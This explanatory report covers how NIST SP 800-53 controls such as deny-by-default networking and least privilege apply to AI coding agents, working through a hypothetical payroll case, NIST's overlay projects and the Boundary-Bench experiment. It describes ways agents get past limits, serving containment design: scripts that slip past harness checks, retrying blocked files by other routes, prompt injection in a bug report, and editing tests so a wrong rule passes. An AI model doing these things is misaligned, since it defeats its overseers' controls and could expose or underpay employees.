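# NIST SP 800-53 Security Controls as Deployment Policies for AI Agents, and Their Technical Enforcement

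## Security controls, baselines and AI agents: the background

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the United States government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a safeguard that an organization builds into a computer system, or into the way people run it, to protect its information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, has published the catalogue since 2005 for information systems of every kind, including office networks, medical devices and weapons. The fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures, foreign intelligence entities and privacy risks.

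Organizations have begun to use the SP 800-53 catalogue for AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task, for instance by running commands on a computer. Someone must decide which servers the agent may contact, which files it may read or change, and what rights its programs have on the machine. SP 800-53 provides an existing vocabulary for those decisions. How much the limits reduce completed work and add to expenses is a separate question from whether they make the deployment secure. Evidence on one does not settle the other, since a limit that the agent never runs into has no effect on its work or expenses but may not improve security either.

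Recent NIST documents refer to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence" (SI). Federal agencies use this term under an executive order of September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The "SI agents" in official titles are ordinary AI agents.

### The catalogue and its users

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Office of Management and Budget Circular A-130 make the controls mandatory for federal information systems, including any that a contractor or another organization operates on an agency's behalf. National security systems follow separate instructions, which draw on the same controls. NIST encourages everyone else, including state, local and tribal governments and private firms, to consider the catalogue.

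Some organizations follow NIST's catalogue closely. One week after NIST issued its newest release, the Texas A&M System announced in *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025) that it had added the release to its own catalogue. Federal agencies also write their own versions. The Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2025) began as a combination of NIST's text, the department's values for the parts NIST leaves open, and the department's existing policies.

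NIST (2025) issued the newest release, 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025, in response to an executive order on cybersecurity. The release deals with software updates and patches. NIST added one control and two enhancements, revised some explanatory text and left the baselines (the starting sets of controls) unchanged. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a running page last updated in July 2026, lists no later release. Two organizations that follow Revision 5 may work from different texts, because NIST let existing users defer the changes made in an earlier patch release.

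### One control taken apart: SC-7

The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and SC for system and communications protection. Each control's identifier combines its family code with a number. SC-7, boundary protection, is the control most relevant to what an agent can reach over a network, and it has every part a control can have.

The base statement has three clauses, which FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorizes cloud services for government use, reproduces from Release 5.2.0 in FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*. An organization must:

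- monitor and control communications at the system's external managed interfaces and at key internal ones;
- place publicly accessible components on subnetworks that are either physically or logically separate from internal networks;
- connect to external networks only through managed interfaces, made up of boundary protection devices that fit the organization's security and privacy architecture.

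A "managed interface" is a crossing point with equipment on it. The discussion after the statement, as copied in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, gives gateways, routers, firewalls and guards as examples. The entry then lists related controls, control enhancements and references.

The words "physically or logically" mark an organization-defined parameter, a blank that the adopting organization must fill in. A parameter is either a selection, where the organization picks from a short list, as here, or an assignment, where it writes its own value. Enhancement SC-7(12), which requires host-based boundary protection, has two assignments, one for the mechanisms and one for the components that get them, as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* shows. The organization's value becomes part of the control, and assessors test the system against the completed sentence.

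An enhancement adds to a control or strengthens it, and an organization cannot adopt an enhancement without its base control. NIST Mapper, an independent website, lists 29 numbered enhancements for SC-7. NIST has withdrawn three of them, leaving 26. The numbers do not rank the enhancements by strength.

SC-7(5) is the important control for agents. It requires organizations to "[d]eny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception", as quoted in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*. The organization chooses whether the rule applies at managed interfaces, to systems it names, or to both. FedRAMP specifies "any systems" for the named systems, according to Cloudaware's *SC-7(5) Deny by Default — Allow by Exception*.

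That blank specifies where the rule applies, but not which destinations stay open, a list engineers call an allowlist. NIST's discussion limits exceptions to connections that are essential and approved, and the organization has to work out which those are. One company could approve a single server and another ten thousand, and both could report that they had adopted SC-7(5). NIST also warns that controls with the same identifier can differ, so organizations that rely on somebody else's controls should examine the parameters.

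### From possible harm to a baseline

No organization is expected to adopt the whole catalogue. For federal systems the choice starts from the harm that a failure could do. Federal Information Processing Standard 199 (FIPS 199) requires an agency to rate that harm as low, moderate or high for each of three losses: loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read the information), of integrity (somebody changes or destroys it improperly) and of availability (the right people cannot get at it). A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's impact level:

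impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) explains that the maximum is taken because the three objectives depend on one another, and a compromise of one usually affects the others. For example, an intruder who can alter a database's access rules can soon read the database too.

SP 800-53B defines three security baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A separate privacy baseline applies at every impact level. Access enforcement (AC-3) and boundary protection (SC-7) are in all three security baselines. Information flow enforcement (AC-4), least privilege (AC-6) and deny by default (SC-7(5)) are only in the moderate and high baselines. The low baseline therefore doesn't require a system to refuse unlisted traffic or to limit each account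 to the access its work needs. Many control enhancements are in no baseline, so they apply only if an organization chooses to add them.

The organization next tailors the baseline to its own system. It can inherit "common controls" that another part of the organization already runs, drop controls that do not apply, or replace an infeasible control with a compensating one that gives comparable protection. It also fills in the parameters, adds controls against particular threats, and writes down implementation details where the catalogue is too general. NIST permits it to weigh cost, schedule and performance, and accepts that a control may be inappropriate if it would interfere with the organization's mission. NIST does not permit arbitrary removal, so the organization has to account for every control in the baseline and record a reason for each one it removes.

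When a community needs the same tailoring, it can do the work once and publish the result as an overlay, which is a set of controls, enhancements and guidance tailored from a baseline for a technology or use. NIST runs a repository where organizations voluntarily share overlays, and it is developing overlays for AI.

NIST distinguishes a system's functionality (its protective features) from assurance (the grounds for confidence that those features are built correctly and have the intended effect). A completed baseline mostly describes functionality, so it does not show that the controls work.

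### A worked case: a coding agent and a payroll repository

A hypothetical contractor maintains payroll software for a federal agency. The source code is in a repository, which stores files and their history. The repository also contains test files that someone carelessly filled with real salaries and bank details. The contractor wants an agent to fix how the software rounds overtime.

A leak of the test files would expose employees' data, so the contractor rates confidentiality moderate. A bad change to the code could cause people to be paid the wrong amounts, so integrity is also moderate. If the repository were unavailable for a day, the installed copy of the software would keep paying salaries, so availability is low. Another assessor might rate these differently, but the highest of the contractor's three ratings is moderate, so it starts from the moderate baseline, which includes least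 privilege and deny by default.

The obvious first fix is to replace the real salaries with invented ones. The catalogue has an enhancement for this, SA-15(12), on minimizing personal information in development and test environments. Confidentiality may then drop to low, but the impact level stays the same because it is set by the highest rating, and integrity is still moderate.

The contractor can now tailor the baseline by removing or adding controls. Since availability is low, it may be able to leave out enhancements that serve availability alone; SP 800-53B uses CP-2(1), on contingency planning, as its example for this pattern of ratings. The baselines also assume that information persists for days or weeks and that a system has several users. Neither assumption holds if the agent works in an environment that disappears after each task, which may justify removing a few more controls,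 with a risk assessment to support the decision. The contractor might also add AC-6(8), on privilege levels for code execution, which is in no baseline but seems well suited to software that writes and runs programs.

The ratings measure how much harm a loss would do. That harm is the same whether a careful employee, a thief or a language model causes the loss, so the agent did not affect the ratings. An organization that replaces a human developer with an agent can follow the procedure fully and keep the same impact level and baseline. Anything specific to agents has to be added through tailoring, which depends on somebody at the contractor knowing what to add.

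### What happens when an agent runs a command

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Developers usually call that software the harness. Claude Code and Codex are examples.

In the payroll case, the harness sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns text. If part of that text is formatted as a tool call, such as a request to run the overtime tests, the harness starts the relevant program. The model has no other way to act on the machine, and may be running in a data centre far from the repository.

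From this point, whenever the test program needs to open a file, start another program or connect to a server, it must send a request to the operating system. The operating system checks the request against the rights of the user account that the program runs under, then performs or refuses it. The harness receives the outcome as text, such as a list of failed tests or the words "permission denied", and adds it to the model's next input, and the loop starts again. If the operating system refuses access to a file, the task continues, and the model's next command may try to reach that file by another route.

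Describing limits on this loop requires a few operating system terms. A child process is a running program that another running program has started, and by default it inherits its parent's account and rights. Root is the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, and ordinary file permissions do not restrict it. A mount attaches a directory or disk at a chosen point in the file tree and can be read-only. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and users but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the rest of the machine. A proxy is a server that receives network requests from other programs and forwards or refuses them.

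The contractor could try to keep the agent out of the old salary files in several ways. It could add a sentence to the model's input forbidding the agent to open them. This is an instruction, and it works only if the model follows it. It could also program the harness to inspect each command before running it. This check is ordinary software, but it covers only what passes through the harness. If the agent writes a script and then asks to run it, the harness may receive little more than the script's name, while the script opens the files as a child process. Or the contractor could run all the agent's commands under an account without permission to read the files. The operating system would then refuse the script, as it would any other program. This is external enforcement, a limit that the environment imposes regardless of what the model outputs. It holds only if the account is set up correctly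 and the agent cannot gain access to one with more permissions.

### What the catalogue leaves open

All three arrangements are meant to achieve the same outcome, and a control's text often deliberately leaves the choice between them to the contractor. In Revision 5, NIST made the controls more "outcome-based" by removing the responsible party from each statement, and it lets organizations implement a control in whatever way suits their mission, within the law. FedRAMP's guidance on the subnetworks in SC-7 also accepts any technical capability that stops traffic from crossing into internal networks without inspection and authorization. This flexibility is sensible for a catalogue that has to cover both supercomputers and office printers, and a text that prescribed particular firewalls would have become outdated. But someone still has to decide how to implement the outcome, whether with a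 proxy, a mount or a user account.

SP 800-53B lists insider threats among the conditions its baselines do not address, so an organization that faces them probably needs additional controls. An AI agent is in an insider's position, even if it is not disloyal, because it has a valid account, a legitimate assignment and access to the files. Its behavior is also hard to predict.

The catalogue's deny-by-default rule works on an erratic program exactly as it works on a predictable one, which is much of its appeal. The organization will find it harder to choose the exceptions for an agent. For conventional payroll software, a developer can read the code and list the servers it contacts. An agent chooses its steps during the task. On one run it may need only the local tests, and on the next it may try to download a library or look up a tax rule on an unforeseen website. The contractor must therefore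 choose between a short list that will block some legitimate work and a generous one that lets the agent reach places no one has considered carefully.

Small configuration mistakes also matter more than they used to. An employee may work for years without noticing an unlocked directory. NIST and its partner agencies advise developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to their paper, quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The advice concerns highly capable agents in training and evaluation, working on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that it may also apply to deployers. A coding agent with a one-hour task is a milder case, but it runs commands in the same way.

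Agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials, as Biometric Update notes, which makes it impossible to tell who or what acted, and with what authority. If the contractor's agent runs under a developer's login and a payroll file disappears, the developer's name will appear in the log.

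## What NIST has published for AI agents, and what is missing

As of December 2, 2026, NIST had not published a set of SP 800-53 controls for AI agents. One NIST project is meant to produce such a set, and another deals with how agents prove their identity and obtain permission to use other systems. SP 800-53 and its baselines are final, but most of what these projects have published on agents since August 2025 is preliminary. It consists mainly of two blog posts and two concept papers, which propose work and ask for comments. NIST has also outlined an overlay for predictive AI. The October 2026 key practices on agent incidents are final. According to National Law Review, they recommend least-privilege access and network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway. The practices are voluntary and are not aimed mainly at deployers.

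### The overlay project

On August 14, 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper and action plan for overlays that would adapt SP 800-53 to AI. It proposed five use cases:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications;
- a single AI agent;
- several AI agents working together;
- security controls for AI developers.

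NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the single-agent case as covering systems that make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The description of the multi-agent case is almost the same, but adds that the agents coordinate their actions. ExecutiveGov gives an example from the concept paper, an office assistant that creates calendar entries. ObjectSecurity, a security vendor, includes coding assistants in the single-agent case, so the payroll contractor's agent would belong there. If the contractor added a second agent to review the first one's changes, the deployment would probably become a multi-agent case. NIST's short descriptions do not mention networks, files or user accounts, so they do not indicate how strict the eventual overlays will be.

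NIST does not require organizations to use the overlays. The concept paper, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, warns that they "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise". An organization would use them on top of the controls it already has.

NIST's timetable has slipped. It first hoped to issue a public draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, in January 2026 it published an annotated outline for predictive AI and planned two drafts by the end of June, one on methodology and one containing the predictive overlay. The agent overlay, NISTIR 8605D, is last in the planned release order and will cover single and multiple agents in one volume. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

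On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the September executive order. The five use cases stayed the same, and documents issued earlier keep their old titles. On December 2, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline. It did not list either of the drafts planned for June or any overlay for agents.

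### What an overlay entry looks like

The January outline, by NIST (2026), is the best available guide to what the agent overlay will contain, because NIST proposes the same entry structure for the whole series. NIST develops each overlay in three steps. It matches the attacks in its own taxonomy of attacks on AI systems to controls that counter them. It then identifies which controls an organization should already have, on the assumption that the system has a moderate impact level and the organization has implemented the moderate baseline. Lastly, it tailors the controls to the use case. Each entry records:

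- the control's identifier and name, and whether the moderate baseline includes it;
- the phases of the AI system's life when it applies (training, deployment, maintenance, or all of them);
- any assumptions, for instance that the organization already runs the base control of an enhancement;
- the tailoring, which can recommend parameter values, change the control's wording, or add to its discussion;
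- the codes of the attacks that the control addresses.

In the entry for AC-6, least privilege, NIST keeps the control's wording and adds a discussion that gives AI agents as an example of the "non-human identities" to which least privilege applies. NIST tells the organization to identify the minimum access rights that users, services, models and data pipelines need for their work. It also suggests that automated components should each have their own identity, and that service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

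Most of the outline is too general to tell the payroll contractor which directories to close. NIST discusses eleven controls but does not change the wording of any of them, and it recommends a parameter value for only one, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. It recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so organizations must still choose the interval themselves. NIST presents the entries as illustrations and lists nearly fifty more candidate controls, so the finished overlays could be more specific.

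Some entries would need new text for agents. SC-7(10) is the enhancement on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information. Its entry in the predictive outline focuses mostly on attackers who extract training data or model details by using the model. The payroll agent could leak data more simply, by uploading the old salary files to a website. The contractor would need a network rule to stop that, and NIST's advice on testing whether a model reveals its training data would not help.

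SC-7(5), which requires denying network traffic by default and allowing it by exception, is not among the worked entries or the further candidates. NIST may have left it out because the moderate baseline already includes it, although that baseline also includes AC-6, which has an entry. The omission matters little for a model that only makes predictions, but an overlay for agents would be much less useful without advice on choosing the exceptions.

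It is also unclear how NIST's method, which starts from attacks, will handle an agent that causes damage without an attacker. If the payroll agent misunderstands its task and deletes the overtime tests, there may be no attack code for the entry to cite. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a new part of its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That guidance would cover how to respond to an incident, but the contractor would still need controls to prevent one.

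### Identity and authorization

NIST's other project belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security designs from commercial products. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposes that the center demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST published it on February 5, 2026, and accepted comments until April 2.

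Suppose the payroll agent requests the overtime code from a repository server. The server must determine which agent is making the request (identification), verify that identity, perhaps with a cryptographic key (authentication), and check whether the agent may read the code (authorization). Under OAuth 2.0, a common authorization standard, another server issues the agent a token, which is data that specifies what its holder may do, and the repository server checks the token before responding. The contractor could issue a token that covers a single repository and expires after an hour. The model could still request the employee database, but the database's server would reject the request because the token does not cover it.

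For now, the proposed project covers only agents inside an enterprise, where the organization can control both the agents and the systems they use, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Its possible uses are office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment, the last of which would include the payroll case. Booth and colleagues name NIST's guidelines on digital identity and on zero trust (an approach that verifies each request instead of trusting everything inside a network), but not SP 800-53. An organization that uses both the identity work and the overlays will therefore have to connect them itself, for example by recording the token's limits as its implementation of AC-6.

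Much of the concept paper consists of questions, some of which the catalogue does not answer. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They ask whether permissions should change when an agent gains a new tool, and how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent assembles from several sources. For example, a user might be allowed to see each payroll table separately but not what the agent can infer by combining them. They also ask which controls limit the damage after a prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page, to get the model to follow them.

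NIST's first blog post on the subject, *Back to the Future* (August 2026), draws on the comments NIST received and warns against several common practices. People share their own passwords with agents and give them long-lived API keys, which are strings that grant access to any program that presents them. Many also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so the agent can do whatever the user can. For local agents, NIST recommends a hardened harness and suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. It adds that even an agent with very narrow permissions might exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

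The post is also skeptical of relying heavily on human approval. If an agent asks for permission too often, users get into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading the request. The payroll contractor could therefore require approval for every command and still have a developer who approves them all without reading them.

A demonstration would help the contractor more than another list of warnings, and the center has begun to plan one. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, in September the center outlined a project to identify, authenticate and authorize agents in a DevSecOps environment, where security checks are part of software development and operation.

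### The ten design tenets

The center's second blog post has the clearest official account of how to enforce limits on agents. On October 27, 2026, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten principles with Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. Biometric Update describes several that bear on enforcement:

- policy separation, which keeps what an agent may do apart from what it decides to try;
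- deterministic access decisions, so that the same request under the same rules and conditions gets the same answer;
- least privilege, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable;
- delegation, which links the agent's own identity to the person or system it works for;
- a tamper-evident record of actions that the agent cannot alter;
- human involvement when the stakes rise.

Policy separation is the most important of these for the payroll contractor. It means not relying on an instruction alone to protect the salary files, because a misleading document that changes what the model tries to do could also defeat that instruction. Biometric Update quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

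The tenets also have to work together. Biometric Update gives the example of a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without access tricks a program that has access into using it for them. An attacker might hide a request for employees' bank details in a bug report that the payroll agent reads. Delegation lets the database server identify the agent and whom it is acting for. Under least privilege, an agent sent to fix overtime rounding has no right to bank details, and policy separation prevents the bug report from granting that right. Because the access decision is deterministic, the server refuses the request however the report is worded. If the contractor had given the agent broad access to the database, however, the server would release the details even though it applied the rules correctly.

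An assessor could not easily certify a system against the tenets, because they are principles in a blog post and have no control numbers, parameters or baselines. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. The center plans demonstrations for enterprises and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example architectures and build details.

### Whether to extend the catalogue

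In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information on securing AI agent systems. The request invited industry, academia and security researchers to help shape future government guidance, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026). NIST must decide how much of that guidance can come from existing controls and standards and how much has to be new.

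NIST's case for building on the catalogue is largely practical. AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, and many organizations already have people and procedures for implementing and assessing SP 800-53 controls. NIST also points out that overlays can modify controls, so organizations don't have to apply the catalogue unchanged. Many of the problems with agents, such as shared passwords and excessive permissions, long predate language models, and NIST argues that the solutions for agents will build on established identity practices.

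The NCCoE concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, and Galluzzo said that more of the commenters favored evolutionary standards than revolutionary ones, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. This is weak evidence that the evolutionary approach would work better, because companies that sell products based on current standards have a reason to prefer it. David Soto, the security chief at the vendor Trellix, also wants the government to modify its existing policies for agents, although he told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting" (*AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*).

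Existing standards may be adequate but not yet implemented in the systems that agents use. In its response to CAISI's request, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that agents expect fine-grained results from an identity and access layer that "is still maturing in its use and deployment". It called the mismatch between these expectations and what organizations have implemented "the gap and our focus area". On this account, a new control would not help much until organizations had built the systems needed to carry it out. For example, the payroll contractor could require separate permissions for each file, but its repository server might only grant access to whole repositories.

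The opposing case rests on how agents behave. One commenter on NIST's August post objected that identity and access management cannot simply be "extended" to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Another noted that an organization authorizes an agent at one moment, but the agent may later switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different path to its goal. Each step could be permitted even though the whole sequence goes beyond what anyone meant to allow. Both are brief blog comments, and several others in the same thread come from companies promoting their own designs, but the problem these two describe is real. The payroll agent needs permission to change the overtime code, and that permission also lets it write a rounding rule that underpays people.

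NIST has conceded part of this in its own documents. The August post calls the security challenges of agents "novel" and says that safeguards in the model alone cannot yet fully solve them. According to MeriTalk, NIST's workshop report warns that traditional incident response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organizations apply them to AI. In the January outline, NIST invited reviewers to propose controls and enhancements that are not in SP 800-53.

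The objection about permissions is a convincing argument against relying on access control alone, but SP 800-53 also contains other kinds of controls. The January outline's candidates include CM-3, which covers controlling changes to a system, and SI-4, which covers monitoring. The contractor could require a developer to review the new rounding rule before it enters the payroll software, which would catch some mistakes that file permissions could not. It is less certain that such reviews can keep up with many agents, and the argument for new controls is stronger there.

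The catalogue already has the controls needed to limit what an agent can reach, but the main gap is the values for those controls. NIST has not specified which destinations belong on a coding agent's allowlist, which directories the agent should be able to write to, or what rights its account should have. The contractor has to choose these values until the agent overlay appears, and perhaps afterwards.

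## Turning the catalogue into levels for an agent's environment

The payroll contractor has a moderate baseline and no official values to put into it for an agent. To turn a control into a setting that a computer can apply, it has to take four steps, which NIST spreads over several documents:

1. choose the control;
2. fill in its parameters and add any detail an engineer would need;
3. pick a mechanism, such as a proxy, a mount or a user account;
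4. name the evidence that would show that the mechanism works.

In the second step, NIST lets an organization go beyond filling in the blanks and refine a control's details, adjust its scope, or apply it several times in different ways to different parts of a system. The organization records these additions in the system's security plan, and it may not change the control's intent or original wording.

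*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* (SP 800-53A; Pillitteri, 2022), a companion guide from NIST, covers the fourth step. Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview the people responsible, or test the mechanism, the three methods listed in the online notes *800-53a*. Testing matters most for limits on an agent, since a firewall rule can look correct in a document but be missing from the machine.

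### Deny by default, step by step

SC-7(5) is an easy choice for the contractor, because the moderate baseline includes it and the old salary files need protection from uploads.

The parameter sets where the rule applies. The contractor names a system, writing "the coding agent's environment" into the blank. It could instead choose "managed interfaces", which include gateways, firewalls, virtualization systems and encrypted tunnels, according to the copy of NIST's discussion in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-7*. But if the only managed interface were the office gateway, the agent would share one set of exceptions with the human developers, who may need hundreds of websites.

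The completed sentence still doesn't name any destinations, so the contractor adds them as implementation detail. The harness has to reach the model provider's server for the agent to run. The agent also needs the repository server and the company's own copy of the Python package index, where it gets libraries. It might sometimes look up a tax rule on a government website, but the contractor puts the relevant tables in the repository instead of allowing this. The entry in the security plan could then read: "The coding agent's environment may connect to the model provider's server, the payroll repository server and the internal package index. It refuses all other traffic, inbound and outbound."

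The contractor's mechanism is a proxy that checks each requested domain against the list, plus a firewall rule that stops programs from bypassing the proxy.

The evidence is mainly tests that someone runs under the agent's account. A request to an unlisted website should fail, even if it uses the site's IP address or comes from a child process. A request for a library from the package index should succeed. Without that last test, a proxy that refused everything would pass, and the contractor would find out from a failed task. An assessor should also compare the proxy's allowlist with the one in the plan, and ask who adds entries when a developer complains.

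These tests would show that the proxy applies the list, but not that the list is safe. If the repository server lets any account create a public project, the agent could publish the salary files through an approved destination.

### Least privilege, step by step

AC-6 is also in the moderate baseline, so the contractor again has no trouble choosing it. The second step is harder than it was for SC-7(5). Somebody has to decide what access the work needs, and the answer depends on the task. For the overtime fix, the contractor might write down that the agent's account may:

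- read the payroll source code, but not the old salary files, which the tests no longer use;
- change the overtime module and add new tests, but not edit the existing tests;
- run the test program;
- do nothing that requires administrator rights.

The rule against editing existing tests is a judgment call. It prevents the agent from changing a test so that a wrong rounding rule passes, but the agent will get stuck if a test is itself wrong. The contractor accepts this because a stuck agent is easier to notice than a wrong rule that passes.

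The mechanism is a separate user account for the agent, with file permissions that match the list and read-only mounts for directories the task never needs to change. NIST allows different scopes for the same control, so human developers can keep wider rights under AC-6 than the agent has.

The tests follow from the list. Under the agent's account, attempts to open an old salary file, edit an existing test or become root should fail, and the overtime tests should run. However, failed attempts only cover actions that somebody thought to try. Least privilege also means that the account has no rights it doesn't need, so someone has to compare the rights it holds with the ones the agent uses. The moderate baseline includes an enhancement for this, AC-6(7), which covers reviewing user privileges. If a month of logs shows that the agent never wrote to one of its writable directories, the contractor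 can revoke write access to it.

### Which requirements can become runtime rules

The contractor could turn SC-7(5) into a rule that a proxy applies without judgment. Writing a rule for AC-6 took more judgment, but the operating system can apply the result. Some requirements never become rules that software can apply. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a "layered translation method" for identifying which ones can. Koch starts from international AI management standards and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework rather than SP 800-53, but the method works on any written requirement.

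Koch first rewrites the requirement as a tuple, which is a fixed sequence of seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The contractor's network rule fits into it as follows.

| Element | Meaning | The contractor's network rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | who acts | the coding agent |
| x | the kind of action | opening a network connection |
| r | the resource to protect, or the outside effect | payroll data leaving the environment |
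| φ | the condition | the destination is not on the allowlist |
| δ | the decision (allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite) | deny |
| ε | the evidence that the control produces | an entry in the proxy's log |
| o | the accountable owner | the contractor's head of security |

The last two elements are easy to forget when writing a firewall rule. Koch requires them because a rule without logs or an owner is hard to audit.

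The next step is to judge whether a computer could enforce the requirement while the agent runs. Koch gives six criteria. A requirement is a good candidate if:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action happens;
- a machine can observe the relevant facts in advance;
- someone can write the policy as a crisp rule;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgment;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
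- the logs can show clearly what the control did.

The network rule meets all six. The proxy receives the destination before the connection opens, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a salary file once it is on a public website.

Koch then assigns the requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer holds the intent, the owner and the exceptions. The design-time layer covers what the agent starts with, such as its tools, credentials and sandbox. The runtime layer allows or refuses individual actions, and the assurance layer consists of logs, audits and reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person.

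Koch tries the method on a hypothetical procurement agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. Two of its five requirements score high on the criteria: only approved vendors may receive orders, and a human must approve any purchase above €5,000. The software can check both the vendor and the price before it sends the order. The requirement that the agent reach only the systems it needs, which is close to AC-6, scores high to medium. The requirement that people can trace and replay every change the agent makes also scores high to medium, because the logging has to happen at runtime but the review comes later.

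The remaining requirement, that the ranking of suppliers should be "fair, explainable, and contestable", scores low. A precise rule could replace it, such as requiring every approved supplier to appear in the top three at least once a quarter. Software could easily enforce that rule, but a ranking could comply and still be unfair to a supplier for the rest of the quarter. Koch warns about translations like this, which narrow a broad requirement into a misleading heuristic. The method leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

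In the payroll case, the requirement that the new rounding rule not underpay anyone would also score low. The contractor can have a developer review the rule and can also run it on past cases with known answers. Both checks belong to the assurance layer.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* is a position paper with one invented example, and Koch calls the criteria heuristics. Two assessors could score the same requirement differently, and nobody has shown that organizations using the method end up with better controls. The method also needs adjusting for coding agents. Koch expects runtime rules to sit mostly where the harness dispatches tool calls, but a coding agent can write a script and run it, and the harness then gets little information about what the script does. Koch also argues that runtime rules work best after the design has narrowed what the agent can reach. Controlling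 a coding agent depends mostly on that narrowing, so the limits belong in the environment.

### Boundary-Bench's axes and levels

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) carries out all four steps for a complete environment. To measure how much security restrictions reduce the work a coding agent completes and increase its cost, the paper introduces Boundary-Bench, an open-source plugin that adds operating-system limits to an existing set of coding tasks.

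In the experiment, an environment's policy has three axes: network egress (traffic leaving the environment), the filesystem, and privilege. Each axis has three possible postures, open (no restrictions), restricted or locked, which gives 27 possible combinations. The experiment uses three policy levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Network | Filesystem | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
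| *Control* | open | open | the agent runs as root |
| *Non-root* | open | open | the agent runs as an ordinary user and cannot become root |
| *NIST-derived high* | only destinations on a fixed allowlist | read-only outside a small writable set | an ordinary user, with further locks in the kernel |

The name *control* is confusing here. It refers to the level with no restrictions, in the experimental sense of a comparison condition, and is unrelated to the controls in SP 800-53.

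The axes are less separate than they look in the table. On Linux, only root can write to most system directories, so an agent that loses root can't install programs in the usual places, even though the filesystem axis is still open at the *non-root* level. That level also has one network restriction, a firewall rule that blocks the agent from the management ports of the company hosting the sandbox. Davidovich and colleagues don't count this rule as part of the network axis.

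*NIST-derived high* tightens all three axes at once, so its effects can be attributed only to the whole configuration, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment doesn't show how much the network rule contributes on its own. This makes the experiment less useful to the payroll contractor, who might prefer one of the 24 untested combinations. For example, an environment that is deleted after each task may not need a read-only filesystem, because any damage to the system directories is deleted too. An allowlist would still be worth having, since deleting the environment doesn't undo a file leak.

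Where NIST gives no values, Davidovich and colleagues had to find their own. They adapted their allowlist of 205 domains from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. Borrowing a vendor's default is reasonable for an experiment that has to run many kinds of tasks, but an organization with one repository and one task could manage with the contractor's three entries.

### The controls behind each axis

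Davidovich and colleagues name the SP 800-53 controls that motivated each axis. The table's last column lists the NIST baselines that include each control.

| Axis | Control | Plain meaning | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | SC-7 | Monitor and control traffic at the system's edges and key internal points | Low, moderate, high |
| Network | SC-7(5) | Refuse all traffic except what the organization has approved | Moderate, high |
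| Network | SC-7(8) | Send outgoing traffic through an authenticated proxy | Moderate, high |
| Filesystem | AC-3 | Enforce the access rights that the organization has approved | Low, moderate, high |
| Filesystem | AC-4 | Enforce rules about where information may flow | Moderate, high |
| Filesystem | AC-4(4) | Stop encrypted information from escaping those rules | High |
| Filesystem | SC-4 | Prevent leaks through resources that users or programs share | Moderate, high |
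| Filesystem | SC-39 | Keep running programs separate from one another | Low, moderate, high |
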